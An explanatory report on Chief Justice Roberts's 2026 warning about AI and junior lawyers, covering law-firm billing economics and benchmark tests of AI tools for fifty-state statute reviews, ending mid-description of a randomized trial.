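# Chief Justice Roberts's warning that AI will make things tough for young lawyers

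## What did Roberts say, and in what setting?

U.S. Chief Justice John G. Roberts Jr. said in March 2026 that in the age of AI "it's going to be really tough for young lawyers." His example was the statute review, in which a lawyer finds and compares every law on a question, often across all fifty states. Law firms used to give that work to junior associates, salaried lawyers in their first few years of practice, and it took them days. Roberts said AI can do it in minutes.

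Roberts made the remark during an onstage conversation in Houston. It was a forecast with no legal force, so no law firm or law school has to act on it. But he has spent more than forty years in and around the legal profession, and much of his forecast can be checked because firms were already using AI for this kind of work when he spoke.

### The conversation at Rice

Rice University's Baker Institute for Public Policy, a nonpartisan research organization, hosted the event on 17 March 2026 to mark Roberts's twenty years on the Supreme Court. It was scheduled for eleven to noon in Rice's Stude Concert Hall, with a livestream for anyone who registered. Lee Rosenthal, a senior judge of the federal trial court for southern Texas, asked the questions, including why Roberts had come back to Rice, where he had spoken thirteen years earlier. *Chief Justice Deflects Criticism of SCOTUS at Texas Appearance*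 (Elliott, 2026) reports his answer that James Baker, his boss in the Reagan White House, had written to invite him and had closed by looking forward to a "favorable response." There is a video of the whole exchange, according to *The Justices' 2026 Events, Appearances and Interviews* (2026), a running list kept by the court-transparency group Fix the Court.

AI was one subject among many that morning, and most of the press passed over it. Rice University's *Dateline Rice for March 18, 2026* (2026) gathers seventeen headlines about the visit. Sixteen concern hostility toward judges or Roberts's defense of the Court, and only the Houston Business Journal led with AI. Bloomberg Government's *Roberts Slams ‘Dangerous’ Attacks on Supreme Court Justices* (2026) points out that these were the chief justice's first public comments since President Trump had attacked the justices who struck down his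 tariffs. Houston Press adds that Trump had gone after Roberts and five colleagues online two days before the visit. The main news was therefore Roberts's statement that personal hostility toward judges has "got to stop." The line about young lawyers became a headline on 19 March in a Business Insider story, which survives in summary in Ground News' *Chief Justice John Roberts says in the age of AI* (2026).

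Roberts began his remarks on technology with the first word processor he ever saw, in 1980, when he was a law clerk (a young lawyer who assists a judge, usually for a year). Rice University's *Inside the court* has the fullest wording of what he then said about AI. He said people thinking of law school "have to realize that it's going to be a different job." A lawyer who wants a question researched will "just ask AI." He acknowledged that "AI will make mistakes, but so do young lawyers."

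People usually defend human beginners by saying that AI gets things wrong. In his offhand last line, Roberts accepts that it does but denies that this settles anything, because beginners get things wrong too. He did not say who errs more often, or whose errors a supervisor will catch more easily. Other judges had already made the comparison and drawn a more cautious lesson. In June 2025 Jane Roth, a federal appeals judge, told lawyers in Delaware to treat an AI program's output like a junior associate's work, which to her meant that someone must verify all of it. Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Judges Advise on AI Lapses, Other Ethical Issues* (2025) quotes her calling the program "a machine with no common sense." Roberts seems to have meant what he said. Seven weeks after Rice, he used nearly the same words at a judicial conference in Hershey, Pennsylvania, this time about associates, according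 to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court justices are not ‘purely political actors,’ Chief Justice Roberts says* (2026).

Some other parts of the Rice remarks survive mainly in secondhand accounts. *Chief Justice John Roberts says AI may make work harder*, an unsigned summary from The Gentle Light, reports that he said future lawyers will need to be nimble and that the work of partners and judges will change too. In the blog post *Chief Justice Roberts Uses Word "Tough" for Future of Young Lawyers*, career coach Genova reports that he also acknowledged there will always be a place for the best and brightest. If that is right, he was more pessimistic about ordinary graduates than about top ones, and did not predict that entry-level jobs would disappear for everyone.

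### How an American lawyer starts out

Knowing where beginning lawyers come from and what they do all day helps explain why faster statute review would be bad news for anyone.

An American lawyer normally earns a four-year college degree, spends three years in law school, and then passes the bar exam of the state where he or she intends to practice. In nearly every state that is enough. New lawyers don't have to serve an apprenticeship, as English solicitors do, so most learn the practical side of the work in their first jobs, handling clients' problems under someone senior.

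At large firms (those with more than 250 lawyers), the main way in is a summer job. The firm employs students as summer associates, typically after their second year of law school, and considers them for permanent jobs after graduation. Some graduates first spend a year or two as law clerks, as Roberts did for two judges in succession. New associates then work for a salary, often for eight years or more, and many leave during that time. The firm picks its new partners, the senior lawyers who typically share in its ownership and profits, from those who stay. It can also make a lateral hire, taking an experienced lawyer from another employer, instead of waiting for its own associates to gain experience.

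Firms have traditionally charged for all this work by the billable hour, which is an hour of work billed to a client at a set rate. If an associate's rate is $500 an hour and a question takes ten hours, the client owes $5,000. Associates therefore record their time in small fractions of an hour, and firms commonly set them a yearly target for billable hours.

A statute review fits this system. Suppose a company with staff in every state wants to know how long it must keep its payroll records. No single law covers this, so an associate has to find the relevant statute in each state, make sure the legislature hasn't amended it, read the definitions to see which employers it covers, look for exceptions in other chapters, and set the fifty answers side by side in a form a partner can use. Little of this takes a senior lawyer's judgment, but it does take patience, and a missed exception in one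 state can make the advice wrong there. Statute review is not the only chore of this type. CEB's *AI Essentials for Law Students* (2025), a guide from a legal publisher, tells students to expect AI in legal research generally and in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the two sides exchange documents, which junior associates often have to sort.

The AI in question is the language model, a system that writes answers to written requests. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting it repeatedly until it predicts well which words come next, and then train it further to follow instructions. A language model can read fifty statutes and draft a comparison far faster than a person can. It can also hallucinate, meaning that it presents a false statement as fact. This happens easily with legal citations because their form is so regular, so a model trained on thousands of them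 can produce a plausible case name, court and page number for a case that does not exist.

Roberts knew about this well before Rice. In a report at the end of 2023, he mentioned lawyers who had filed briefs citing non-existent cases and added in parentheses, "Always a bad idea" (WSVN, *Roberts warns of AI dehumanizing the law in year end report*). Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, was caught that year after giving his own defense lawyer citations from an AI tool that turned out to be fake (Howe, 2023, *AI won’t displace human judges, but will affect judiciary, Roberts says*).

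### How much weight the opinion carries

A chief justice presides over the Supreme Court but has one vote among nine. He makes law only by joining a majority that decides an actual case, so his remarks to an audience do not make law. A story Roberts told at Rice illustrates this, though he told it to praise courage. George Washington once asked John Jay, the first chief justice, for legal advice about staying neutral in a war between France and England. Jay declined. According to Elliott's report, Roberts said Jay answered that he now headed another branch of government and was not the president's lawyer.

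Roberts also has administrative duties, which bring him closer to AI. He presides over the Judicial Conference of the United States (2026), the body of senior judges that makes policy for the federal courts, and its committees work on the rules that litigants must follow. By his own account, he leaves the substance to others. He told Rosenthal that the trial judges on the committees are the experts and described himself as "staying in my lane," according to a transcript in *Other Comments From Chief Justice Roberts*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The committees have made little progress on AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials edging toward shelving the project amid disputes that include how to define AI. Even if the committees produced a rule about evidence or court filings, it would not govern how many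 graduates private firms hire.

So the remark's credibility depends on how much Roberts knows. He knows a lot about the work of young lawyers. He clerked for two judges, served in the White House and the Justice Department, and often argued before the Supreme Court as a private lawyer. He has been a judge since 2003 and has worked with new law clerks every year, but his experience of a firm's daily business is more than twenty years old.

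Roberts claims no expertise in AI. When his son showed him that it could write a song about the family dog, he was left "completely befuddled," according to Business Insider, as quoted by Ground News. At Hershey he called himself "absolutely intimidated by it." *Memorable moments from Chief Justice John Roberts' remarks to 4th Circuit judges* (Dallas, 2025) records that when he was asked in June 2025 how the Court was handling cybersecurity and AI, he named Justice Clarence Thomas as the technologically sophisticated one and said, "I do what he tells me to do." TribLive notes that Roberts is known for drafting his opinions by hand. He has also had little practice with AI at work, because the Court avoids it over security concerns, according to Justice Amy Coney Barrett in Bloomberg Government's *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns*.

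It seems fair to trust Roberts's account of the work junior associates used to do, but to look elsewhere for proof that AI can now do it.

### What he had said before

Roberts had been talking about AI in public for eight years by the time he came to Rice, but his worry about young lawyers' careers came later than his other concerns about it.

In 2018 Roberts spoke at his daughter's high school graduation in Maryland and told the class to "beware the robots." ABA Journal's *'Beware the robots,' chief justice tells high school graduates* reports that he was concerned about software that picks what people read and watch based on what they have already read and watched, and about politicians who use it to find out what voters want to hear. It does not mention any comments about jobs. "I worry that we will start thinking like machines," he said. He suggested putting the phone away and sitting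 and thinking for half an hour a day.

Roberts devoted his annual report on the federal courts to AI at the end of 2023, a year in which chatbots had passed law school exams. He was fairly hopeful. He wrote that AI could widen access to legal information, including for people who cannot afford a lawyer, and TribLive quotes his prediction that legal research may soon be "unimaginable" without it. He also asked for "caution and humility" in its use, citing the risks to privacy and the danger of "dehumanizing the law." The jobs he discussed were those of judges, and Howe reports that he expected human judges to "be around for a while." He acknowledged that tennis now uses cameras to call the lines, but argued that legal questions often fall into gray areas that need human judgment.

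In May 2025, Roberts told some 400 people about to start work, at Georgetown's law school, that the challenges facing young lawyers and the skills they need, including AI, had changed a great deal since his own day. "The skills to be a good lawyer, they evolve," he said, according to Georgetown Law's *A ‘Basic Proposition’* (2025). Speakers often say such things to graduating classes, and the remark assumes that the graduates will have jobs in which to use the new skills.

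Ten months later, at Rice, Roberts's tone was different, though his underlying observation that AI is good at legal research had hardly changed. In 2023 he had treated that as help for anyone who needs research done, but in 2026 he focused on the people firms had been paying to do it. The second view follows easily from the first, because when a tool saves a client four days of an associate's time, the associate loses four days of work.

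It is less clear what Roberts meant by "really tough." He may have meant that firms will hire fewer beginners, which fits the statute review example, since a task that takes minutes needs fewer people. Or he may have meant that firms will keep hiring but expect far more of first-year lawyers, which is closer to the advice about a "different job" and the need to be nimble.

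## Why do law firms hire beginners, and what changes when their work takes minutes?

Law firms hire beginners because they can sell their hours now and because some may become partners in ten years. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, similarly says in Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* that junior work has always served both billing and training. When a statute review takes minutes instead of days, a firm that charges by the hour has much less time to bill. Whether it then hires fewer beginners depends on how it sets its prices and how much more legal work clients buy once the work is cheap.

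### How partners earn money from associates

The Law Society of Ireland's *The profit motive* describes how to calculate a firm's surplus on an associate: convert the associate's yearly pay and bonus into a cost per billed hour, then subtract that cost from the fees. The surplus first covers overhead, such as rent and software, and the rest goes to the partners. If an associate costs $450,000 a year, including overhead, and bills 1,800 hours, each billed hour costs the firm $250. If clients pay $600 an hour, the firm clears $350 an hour, or $630,000 over the year.

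A partner can work only so many billable hours, but several associates can work under one partner. Three associates like this one would produce a surplus of $1.89 million. The number of associates per partner is called the firm's leverage. David Maister, a consultant to professional firms, argued in *Managing the Professional Service Firm* that the mix of junior and senior staff matters most in reconciling what clients want, what employees want and what the owners want to earn.

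Maister also had a formula for what each partner takes home. Maister (1994), in *Results and Rewards in the Multi-Group Firm*, multiplies four things: margin, hourly rate, utilization (how many hours the average lawyer bills) and leverage. Rate times utilization gives the fees that an average lawyer brings in, so the formula shortens to three terms:

Profit per partner = margin × fees per lawyer × lawyers per partner

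Margin is the share of fees left as profit after expenses. Fees per lawyer is the firm's total fees divided by all its lawyers, including partners. Lawyers per partner is leverage plus one, because it also counts the partner, so a firm with 2.5 associates per partner has 3.5 lawyers per partner. The formula holds for any firm because fees and lawyers cancel out, leaving profit divided by partners. It is useful because it shows where a firm's profit comes from.

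KM/JD Consulting's *Law Firm Profitability Cases* (2011) has an example of a firm with 100 partners and 250 associates. Each partner bills 1,500 hours at $600 an hour, and each associate 2,000 hours at $300. Fees total $240 million, of which associates bring in $150 million. Expenses of $144 million leave a profit margin of 40%. Multiplying that margin by fees per lawyer (about $686,000) and by the number of lawyers per partner (3.5) gives a profit of $960,000 per partner.

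If AI removes a fifth of the associates' billed hours and nothing else changes, fees fall by $30 million, expenses stay the same, and profit per partner drops by almost a third, to $660,000. The partners could recover the money by raising the associates' rate from $300 to $375, or by finding new work to fill the hours. They could also employ fewer associates. If 200 associates with AI can bring in what 250 used to, the number of lawyers per partner falls, but fees per lawyer and margin both rise, and the partners earn more. For decades, partners with plenty of work could increase their own profits by hiring another beginner, but AI could remove that incentive.

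### Which of their tasks resemble a statute review

Junior associates at large firms mostly do research, document review, first drafts and checking. Roberts's statute review is research, and searching for court decisions is similar work. Document review is similar too, since the associate reads a lot of text to answer the same question throughout, such as whether the other side in a lawsuit is entitled to see a given email.

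First drafts resemble Roberts's example when the document is standard. In a hypothetical from Above the Law (2025), a company needs an everyday agreement to keep business information secret. A law firm associate spends about four hours drafting it, which costs the company $2,000. According to the article, AI can do such a task in minutes. A first draft of an unusual contract is less like Roberts's example, because the associate has to work out what the client needs before writing anything.

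Checking means confirming that a cited law exists, is still in force and supports the sentence that cites it. AI can do some of this work but also adds to it, because someone has to check what the AI wrote.

Some clients already expect lower bills when AI saves lawyers time. Amitabh Lal Das, the chief legal officer of Hyundai Motor India, said in August 2026 that AI could finish an associate's seven-hour task in ten minutes, so firms should bill fewer hours (Thyagarajan, *Law firms should bill fewer hours when AI cuts time spent*, 2026).

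### One statute review at two prices

In an illustrative case, a fifty-state review takes an associate 24 hours, and the client pays $14,400 at $600 an hour. With AI, the search takes 15 minutes and the associate spends four hours checking the result, so the client pays $2,550 for 4.25 hours. The firm can't keep charging for 24 hours, because professional ethics rules let a lawyer who bills by the hour charge only for time worked. To keep its revenue, the firm would need about 5.6 times as many such jobs or a rate of nearly $3,400 an hour.

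Suppose instead that the firm quotes a fixed fee of $10,000 for the same review, and that the associate costs it $250 an hour. Without AI, the firm spends $6,000 on the job and makes a $4,000 profit. With AI, the cost falls to about $1,060 and the profit rises to about $8,940.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Associate's hours | 24 | 4.25 |
| Cost to the firm at $250 an hour | $6,000 | $1,062.50 |
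| Client's bill at $600 an hour | $14,400 | $2,550 |
| Firm's profit when it bills by the hour | $8,400 | $1,487.50 |
| Firm's profit on a $10,000 fixed fee | $4,000 | $8,937.50 |

The client gets the whole saving under hourly billing. People who worry about law firms' profits often recommend fixed fees because the firm then keeps the saving, at least until a competitor quotes less. The firm could cut its fee to about $5,060 and still make the $4,000 it made before.

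A fixed fee makes it easier for the firm to afford to keep its associates, but it doesn't give them more work, because the review takes 4.25 hours with AI however the client pays. An associate who works 1,800 hours a year could do 75 of these reviews without AI and more than 420 with it. Unless clients order 5.6 times as many reviews, the firm has less for its associates to do.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that checking takes four hours. If checking took twelve hours, the firm would need only about twice as many jobs.

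Firms also lose less than the full value of the hours AI removes, because clients already decline to pay for part of associates' work. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), which draws on the results of 184 firms, puts associates' realization at 85.6%, the lowest of any group of lawyers. Realization is the share of the value of a lawyer's work that the firm gets paid for. At that rate, about three and a half hours of a 24-hour review bring in nothing, and AI can remove those without reducing the firm's revenue. But AI removes almost twenty hours in the example, so the unpaid hours account for less than a fifth of the reduction.

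### Fewer beginners, or as many?

This arithmetic is nearly enough to support the pessimistic prediction that firms will hire fewer beginners. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that firms are racing to build what their lawyers know into AI tools, which could mean they are preparing for a world that needs fewer human lawyers. Above the Law describes an existential threat to the law firm pyramid, in which a few partners sit above many associates.

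Optimists reply that clients will ask for more legal work when it costs less. The strong form of this argument is called the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. A company that would never have spent $14,400 on an answer covering all fifty states might well spend $2,550, and might ask again every year to keep the answer current. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler makes a broader case. It expects the investment funds it represents to use AI to look at more deals and close more of them, its technology and life sciences clients to produce more inventions that need protecting, and AI itself to cause a steady stream of disputes. The firm has an obvious interest in believing this, though it concedes that clients will use the same AI tools to take routine work back from their lawyers.

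That concession considerably weakens the argument for beginners. Companies probably won't order more than five times as many statute reviews, since only so many questions need an answer from all fifty states. But the lost hours could return through other tasks. A new lawsuit or merger creates many kinds of work, some of which has traditionally gone to associates. Extra demand could therefore keep beginners employed, but only if firms find enough tasks in those new matters that beginners do better than AI.

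Firms' need for future partners, which optimists also point to, protects fewer jobs than it might seem to. A firm that hires no beginners this year will have no associates with eight years' experience eight years from now, but large firms have always hired many more beginners than they would make partners. They could afford to because the ones who left had paid their way in billed hours. A firm that wanted only successors could hire far fewer, or it could let other firms do the training and then hire laterally, which works until too many firms try it. Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026) speculates that firms already lean toward lateral hires, who need less training and whose work they can charge more for.

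### Prices have gone up, and mostly by the hour

Fixed fees aren't yet spreading fast in the United States, though the example suggests firms should be adopting them as they adapt to AI. Thomson Reuters finds that 90% of what companies spend on outside lawyers is still billed under standard hourly arrangements. It says clients are waiting for firms to propose something better, while firms complain that clients convert every proposal back into an hourly rate and compare it with last year's.

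Fixed fees are more common in the UK and Ireland than in the US. They account for 53% of matters there and hourly billing for 32%, according to Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* (2026), a promotional article. The gap between the countries is probably smaller than it looks, because the American figure is based on money, while the UK and Ireland figures are based on the number of matters, so a simple house purchase counts as much as a huge lawsuit.

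American firms have raised their hourly rates. *Gen AI Unlikely to Bring Down Law Firm Rates* (Joyner, 2025) reported a survey in which 53% of respondents at law firms expected AI to leave their rates unchanged, 20% expected it to raise them and only 7% expected it to lower them. Rates at the average firm rose 7.3% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation. In the first quarter of 2026 they were 7.0% higher than a year earlier, according to Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026). The highest associate rates are approaching $2,500 an hour and are rising faster than partners' rates, as Law360's *Associate Rates Hit $2,500 Per Hour, Outpacing Partner Hikes* reports from data on corporate legal bills. That is still well short of the $3,400 in the example, and few firms can charge anything close to it.

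Firms don't seem to use AI to justify these increases. Thomson Reuters found that their leaders were more worried about proving that the firms are worth their current rates.

### Are clients refusing to pay for junior time?

Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi have asked their outside lawyers why bills aren't falling if AI makes the work faster, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026). In November 2026, leading general counsel, the lawyers who run companies' legal departments, warned firms to pass on the savings or risk losing work, as Legal Futures' *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (2026) reports. *The 3-Hour Lawyer* (Davidoff, 2026) argues that clients won't pay for a growing range of work, a trend that began with their written billing rules and that AI will speed up. Thomson Reuters' account of the Legalweek conference (2026)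 reports that some clients insist that their firms use AI and then refuse to pay for the work done with it.

The evidence that clients refuse to pay for beginners in particular is weaker. Artificial Lawyer mentions this refusal only as one of several guesses about why firms' intake of new graduates has stayed flat. The 85.6% realization figure is more solid, but it covers associates of every level, and a firm may write off hours because a partner thought the work was slow rather than because the client objected.

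Surveys of clients suggest that savings have started to appear. The Association of Corporate Counsel (2025), which represents in-house lawyers, and Everlaw, which sells software for sorting legal documents, surveyed 657 in-house lawyers in thirty countries. Nearly 60% had noticed no savings from their outside firms' use of AI, and 58% said this was because firms had not adjusted their prices. Only 13% pointed to fewer billable hours, according to LawFuel's *From 40 Hours To 4*. Pasternak's *New Research* (2026) reports that when Everlaw surveyed 300 in-house lawyers in the United States a year later, only 8% reported no savings. About 56% called their savings moderate and 13% called them significant.

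A change that large in one year is somewhat suspect because the two surveys asked different groups of people, Everlaw benefits if companies believe AI saves money, and respondents judged for themselves what counted as "moderate". Clients may well be paying less for particular jobs, but they are not paying less overall, since law firms' revenue rose 12.4% in the first half of 2026, according to Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026).

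Some alternatives to ordinary hourly billing could help beginners. Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) describes blended fees, under which the client pays the same rate for a partner's time as for an associate's. A firm paid that way earns more when it gives work to its cheaper lawyers. Jonah Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown, told the journal that a move away from hourly billing could lead firms to give newer lawyers more responsibility.

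### Work is leaving law firms, and more is arriving

A client that dislikes the bill can also do the work itself. In Everlaw's 2026 survey, 54% of legal departments that use law firms said they were already sending out less work because of AI, and another 44% expected to within a year. The previous year's survey asked which kinds of work they saw most opportunity to handle themselves. According to Everlaw's *In-House Teams Turn to GenAI for Efficiency*, 78% named drafting, 71% contracts and 62% legal research, but only 29% named litigation and 29% mergers and acquisitions. The top three closely resemble a junior associate's usual work. A second Thomson Reuters account (2026) reports that a Legalweek attendee also observed clients using AI to take work in-house.

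Nine in ten in-house legal teams are moving work away from law firms or considering it, according to an Axiom report covered in *9 in 10 in-house legal teams move or consider moving work* (Taylor, 2026). Axiom supplies companies with lawyers as an alternative to law firms. "Considering" could also mean anything from a passing thought to a detailed plan.

Firms are billing more hours, so clients do not appear to have withdrawn work on the scale these surveys suggest. In January 2026 Thomson Reuters forecast that demand, measured in billable hours worked, would be shrinking by the middle of the year. Instead demand grew 2.7% in the first quarter, and by August it was on course for its best year since 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026). The share of the working day that lawyers bill also rose from 28% in 2016 to 39% in 2025, and Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026)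 projects 42% for 2026. Clio sells AI tools to law firms, but its figures come from tens of thousands of firms' own records.

The surveys and the billing data can both be right, because a survey counts a company that sends out slightly less work the same as one that has halved it. Tariffs and abrupt changes in regulation also gave companies more legal problems. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) says AI-related work lifted demand too, as Lowenstein Sandler would have predicted. In Bloomberg Law's *Legal Teams Lean More on Outside Providers and AI, Survey Shows* (2026), 47% of companies' chief lawyers said they rely on outside providers to handle increases in work and risk, up from 32% a year before. These "providers" may include businesses other than law firms.

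Some of the work moved to cheaper firms. Lawyers at the hundred largest American firms by revenue now have an average standard rate above $1,000 an hour, compared with roughly $600 elsewhere. In the second half of 2025, hours grew nearly 5% at midsize firms and less than 2% at the top hundred. When a beginner's task moves to a midsize firm, a beginner there can still do it, probably for a lower salary.

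In the second quarter of 2026, associates' hours rose solidly while those of equity partners, who own a share of the firm, slipped. Thomson Reuters notes that associates still bring in far more than they cost. So by mid-2026 the old arrangement was making partners plenty of money, and AI had not visibly reduced associates' total work. But associates range from recent law graduates to lawyers about to make partner, and firms could be giving the extra hours to the experienced ones while using AI for the statute reviews.

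## Can AI do a statute review in minutes?

AI can search the laws of all fifty states on one question in under an hour, and in a 2026 test it found 135 laws that a team of government lawyers had missed. But searching is only part of a statute review, and no published study seems to have timed a lawyer doing the whole job with AI, including checking the results. The system in that test is a university research tool, and two commercial products marketed as doing the same thing in minutes got more than a third of the answers wrong.

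### How an associate does it

Suppose an associate is asked which states let people keep unemployment benefits that were overpaid because the state's own staff made a mistake. The associate first has to make the question precise. Some states forgive the debt only if repaying it would cause hardship, and the fifty answers won't be comparable unless the associate decides whether those states count.

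The next step is to search each state's code, the official collection of its statutes arranged by subject. Keywords help, but legislatures word the same idea differently. For example, a search for "agency error" would miss that California forgives some overpayments when recovering them would be "against equity and good conscience."

Then the associate reads each law closely. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence in Utah's statute that only stops the agency from charging its attorney fees on overpayments it caused. The person still owes the money, though the sentence looks like it forgives the debt.

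Checking that a law is current takes care too, because legislatures often leave expired rules in the code. Vermont's code still contains a test for extended benefits that stopped applying in 1993. Some states will have put the rule in a regulation instead of a statute, so the associate has to check the regulations before filling in the table of fifty answers.

### How an AI system does it

Many legal AI tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database for the passages closest to the question and a language model writes an answer from them. This suits questions that a few documents can settle, but a statute review needs every relevant law, and a passage from a statute often makes no sense alone. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) cites a federal provision that begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" and later mentions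 moving agencies into "the Corporation." A reader has to go back to the start of the sentence to learn that this is one item in a plan the president must send to Congress, and to a different section to learn which corporation it means.

Surani and colleagues, who work at Stanford, designed their Statutory Research Assistant, or STARA, around this problem. It works in four steps:

1. Software divides a legal code into pieces of about a thousand words. It attaches to each piece the headings above it, the definitions of its terms, and any part of a sentence that the division cut off.
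2. The user describes what counts as a relevant law, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria.
3. A broad keyword filter cuts the code down to several thousand pieces. The user can skip this step and search everything, which costs more.
4. A language model reads the remaining pieces one at a time. It marks each as relevant or not, gives a reason, and extracts any details the user asked for, such as the penalty for a crime.

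The user gets a list of laws with citations and reasons. Reading thousands of provisions instead of the closest few takes much more computing than RAG, but it gives the system a chance of finding everything. The 2025 tests used Llama 3.3, a language model that Meta released in December 2024 and that is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. STARA can now search the codes of all fifty states, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* by RegLab, the Stanford lab behind the project.

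### Recall and precision

Researchers score a search like this on recall and precision. Recall is the share of relevant laws that the search finds, and precision is the share of its results that are relevant. Suppose 20 states have a certain law, and a search lists 24 states, 18 of which have it. Its recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and its precision is 18 out of 24, or 75%.

A search can get perfect recall simply by listing all fifty states, since it will never miss one, but its precision in this example is only 40%.

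Low recall is usually the bigger risk for lawyers, because the table gives them no citation to check for a law it omits. If the table includes a law that doesn't belong, anyone who opens the cited statute can see the mistake.

### Searching a single code

Surani and colleagues tested STARA on three lists that people had already tried to compile. They compared its list of federal crimes with a 2019 list from researchers at two think tanks, who had searched the federal code for phrases typical of criminal laws. They compared its list of reports that federal agencies owe Congress with the official list kept by the clerk of the House of Representatives. For San Francisco's many commissions and boards, they worked with the city attorney's office, which had its own list.

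| What STARA looked for | Already on the human list | Newly found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 99.8% | 98% |
| Reports owed to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 99.5% | 96% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 100% | 94% |

In the San Francisco test, STARA searched the city's code and 15,833 resolutions in 20 minutes, using 86 cents' worth of computing. Two city employees spent about two hours on part of the same material. One found 60% of the known commissions in it, and the other found 86%. The researchers estimated that the full job would take a person 8.5 to 13 hours at that pace and cost about $3,000.

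These scores are excellent but less certain than they look. The researchers estimated precision by checking 50 results for each task, so 98% means 49 of the 50 were right. They measured recall against the human lists, but people and STARA both rely partly on keywords, so both may have missed some of the same laws.

A lawyer also needs to know what each law provides, and STARA was worse at that. When it had to give the prohibited conduct, the seriousness of the offense and the penalty, only 76% of its entries were complete and correct, though the same language model scored just 28% without STARA's preparation of the text. For a partner who wants a table comparing fifty laws, this accuracy matters at least as much as the near-perfect recall.

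General AI tools did very badly at listing federal crimes. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, found 14% of the known ones in the best of three attempts. OpenAI's equivalent found 4%. The legal database Westlaw has an AI tool for comparing laws across jurisdictions, which found 7%. Roberts said lawyers will "just ask AI," but a lawyer who did that for this task in early 2025 would have missed at least six in seven of the known crimes. Newer versions may do better, but a tool that gathers and summarizes some good sources is still the wrong design for compiling a complete list.

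### Searching fifty states

A fifty-state review is harder because each legislature uses its own terms and organizes its code in its own way. The best test of such a review comes from unemployment insurance. Every year, a team of lawyers at the US Department of Labor spends more than six months comparing the states' laws on 101 points and publishes the results in about 200 pages of tables. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) turned this work into LaborBench, a benchmark, or standard set of questions for comparing AI systems.

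Afane and colleagues gave 1,647 of its yes-or-no questions to STARA and the AI survey tools from Westlaw and its main rival, LexisNexis. LexisNexis advertises that its tool does "in minutes" what used to take weeks, which is close to what Roberts said. Accuracy in the table is the share of all answers, yes or no, that matched the Labor Department's.

| | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
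| Answering yes every time | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Best RAG system from the 2025 study | 66% | 81% | 57% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| STARA, after correcting the official answers | 92% | 89% | 94% |

The two commercial tools made opposite errors when asked which states give people who earned too little in the usual period a second way to qualify for benefits. The right answer seems to be 39 states, but Westlaw AI listed 49 and Lexis+ AI listed 19. An associate would have to redo most of the work either way, to remove the wrong states from the first list or find those missing from the second.

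The last row of the table needs explaining. STARA reported 181 laws that were absent from the Labor Department's tables, and these at first counted as errors. When the researchers read the statutes, they found that 135 were real laws the government's lawyers had missed. Maryland and Vermont, for example, had programs that let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business, and West Virginia had a law letting officials recover food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. The official tables lacked nine such laws for Michigan alone. So even specialists with six months to work make the kind of mistakes that partners worry about from junior associates.

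The fair comparison with the commercial tools uses STARA's 83% rather than its 92%, because the researchers made a full set of corrections only for STARA. Westlaw AI also accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context they gave the other tools. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA, and they prepared keyword filters for each batch of questions, which an ordinary user might do less well. The test also covered only unemployment insurance law. Still, the gap between 83% and 64% is too large for these points to explain away easily, especially since Lexis+ AI had room for the full questions.

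Most of STARA's remaining mistakes came from steps that an associate would recognize. It sometimes treated expired rules as current, such as a Michigan formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000, although the questions included no instructions for handling expired rules. It missed laws whose unusual wording didn't match the keyword filter. It also missed rules in Utah, Oregon and Nevada on looking for part-time work, because the test searched only statutes and those states keep the rules elsewhere.

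Even at 92% accuracy, a table of fifty states would have about four wrong answers to fix. At 83% it would have eight or nine. Lexis+ AI would get about 18 wrong, and Westlaw AI about 21.

STARA needs about 3.3 hours to answer one question for all fifty states, or 50 minutes if it works on four states at a time. More computers would make it faster, since it can handle each state separately. Lexis+ AI is quicker, but its speed seems to reduce its accuracy. On a sample of 24 answers, it got 66% right when the researchers asked about the whole country at once and 83% when they asked about three states at a time.

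### What happens when people work with AI

A law firm would have a lawyer use the AI rather than rely on the AI alone. Several randomized trials have measured how AI assistance affects the speed and quality of legal work, though mostly with law students and on tasks other than statute reviews.

The best-known trial is Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), *AI-Powered Lawyering*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2025. It involved 127 students from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan. They did six tasks, including writing to a client, drafting a contract and analyzing a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry et al., 2024), the trial's public registration, describes the tasks as typical of a junior associate's job. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent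 AI, a RAG tool for lawyers (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). o1-preview was an early reasoning model, a type that works through a problem before answering.

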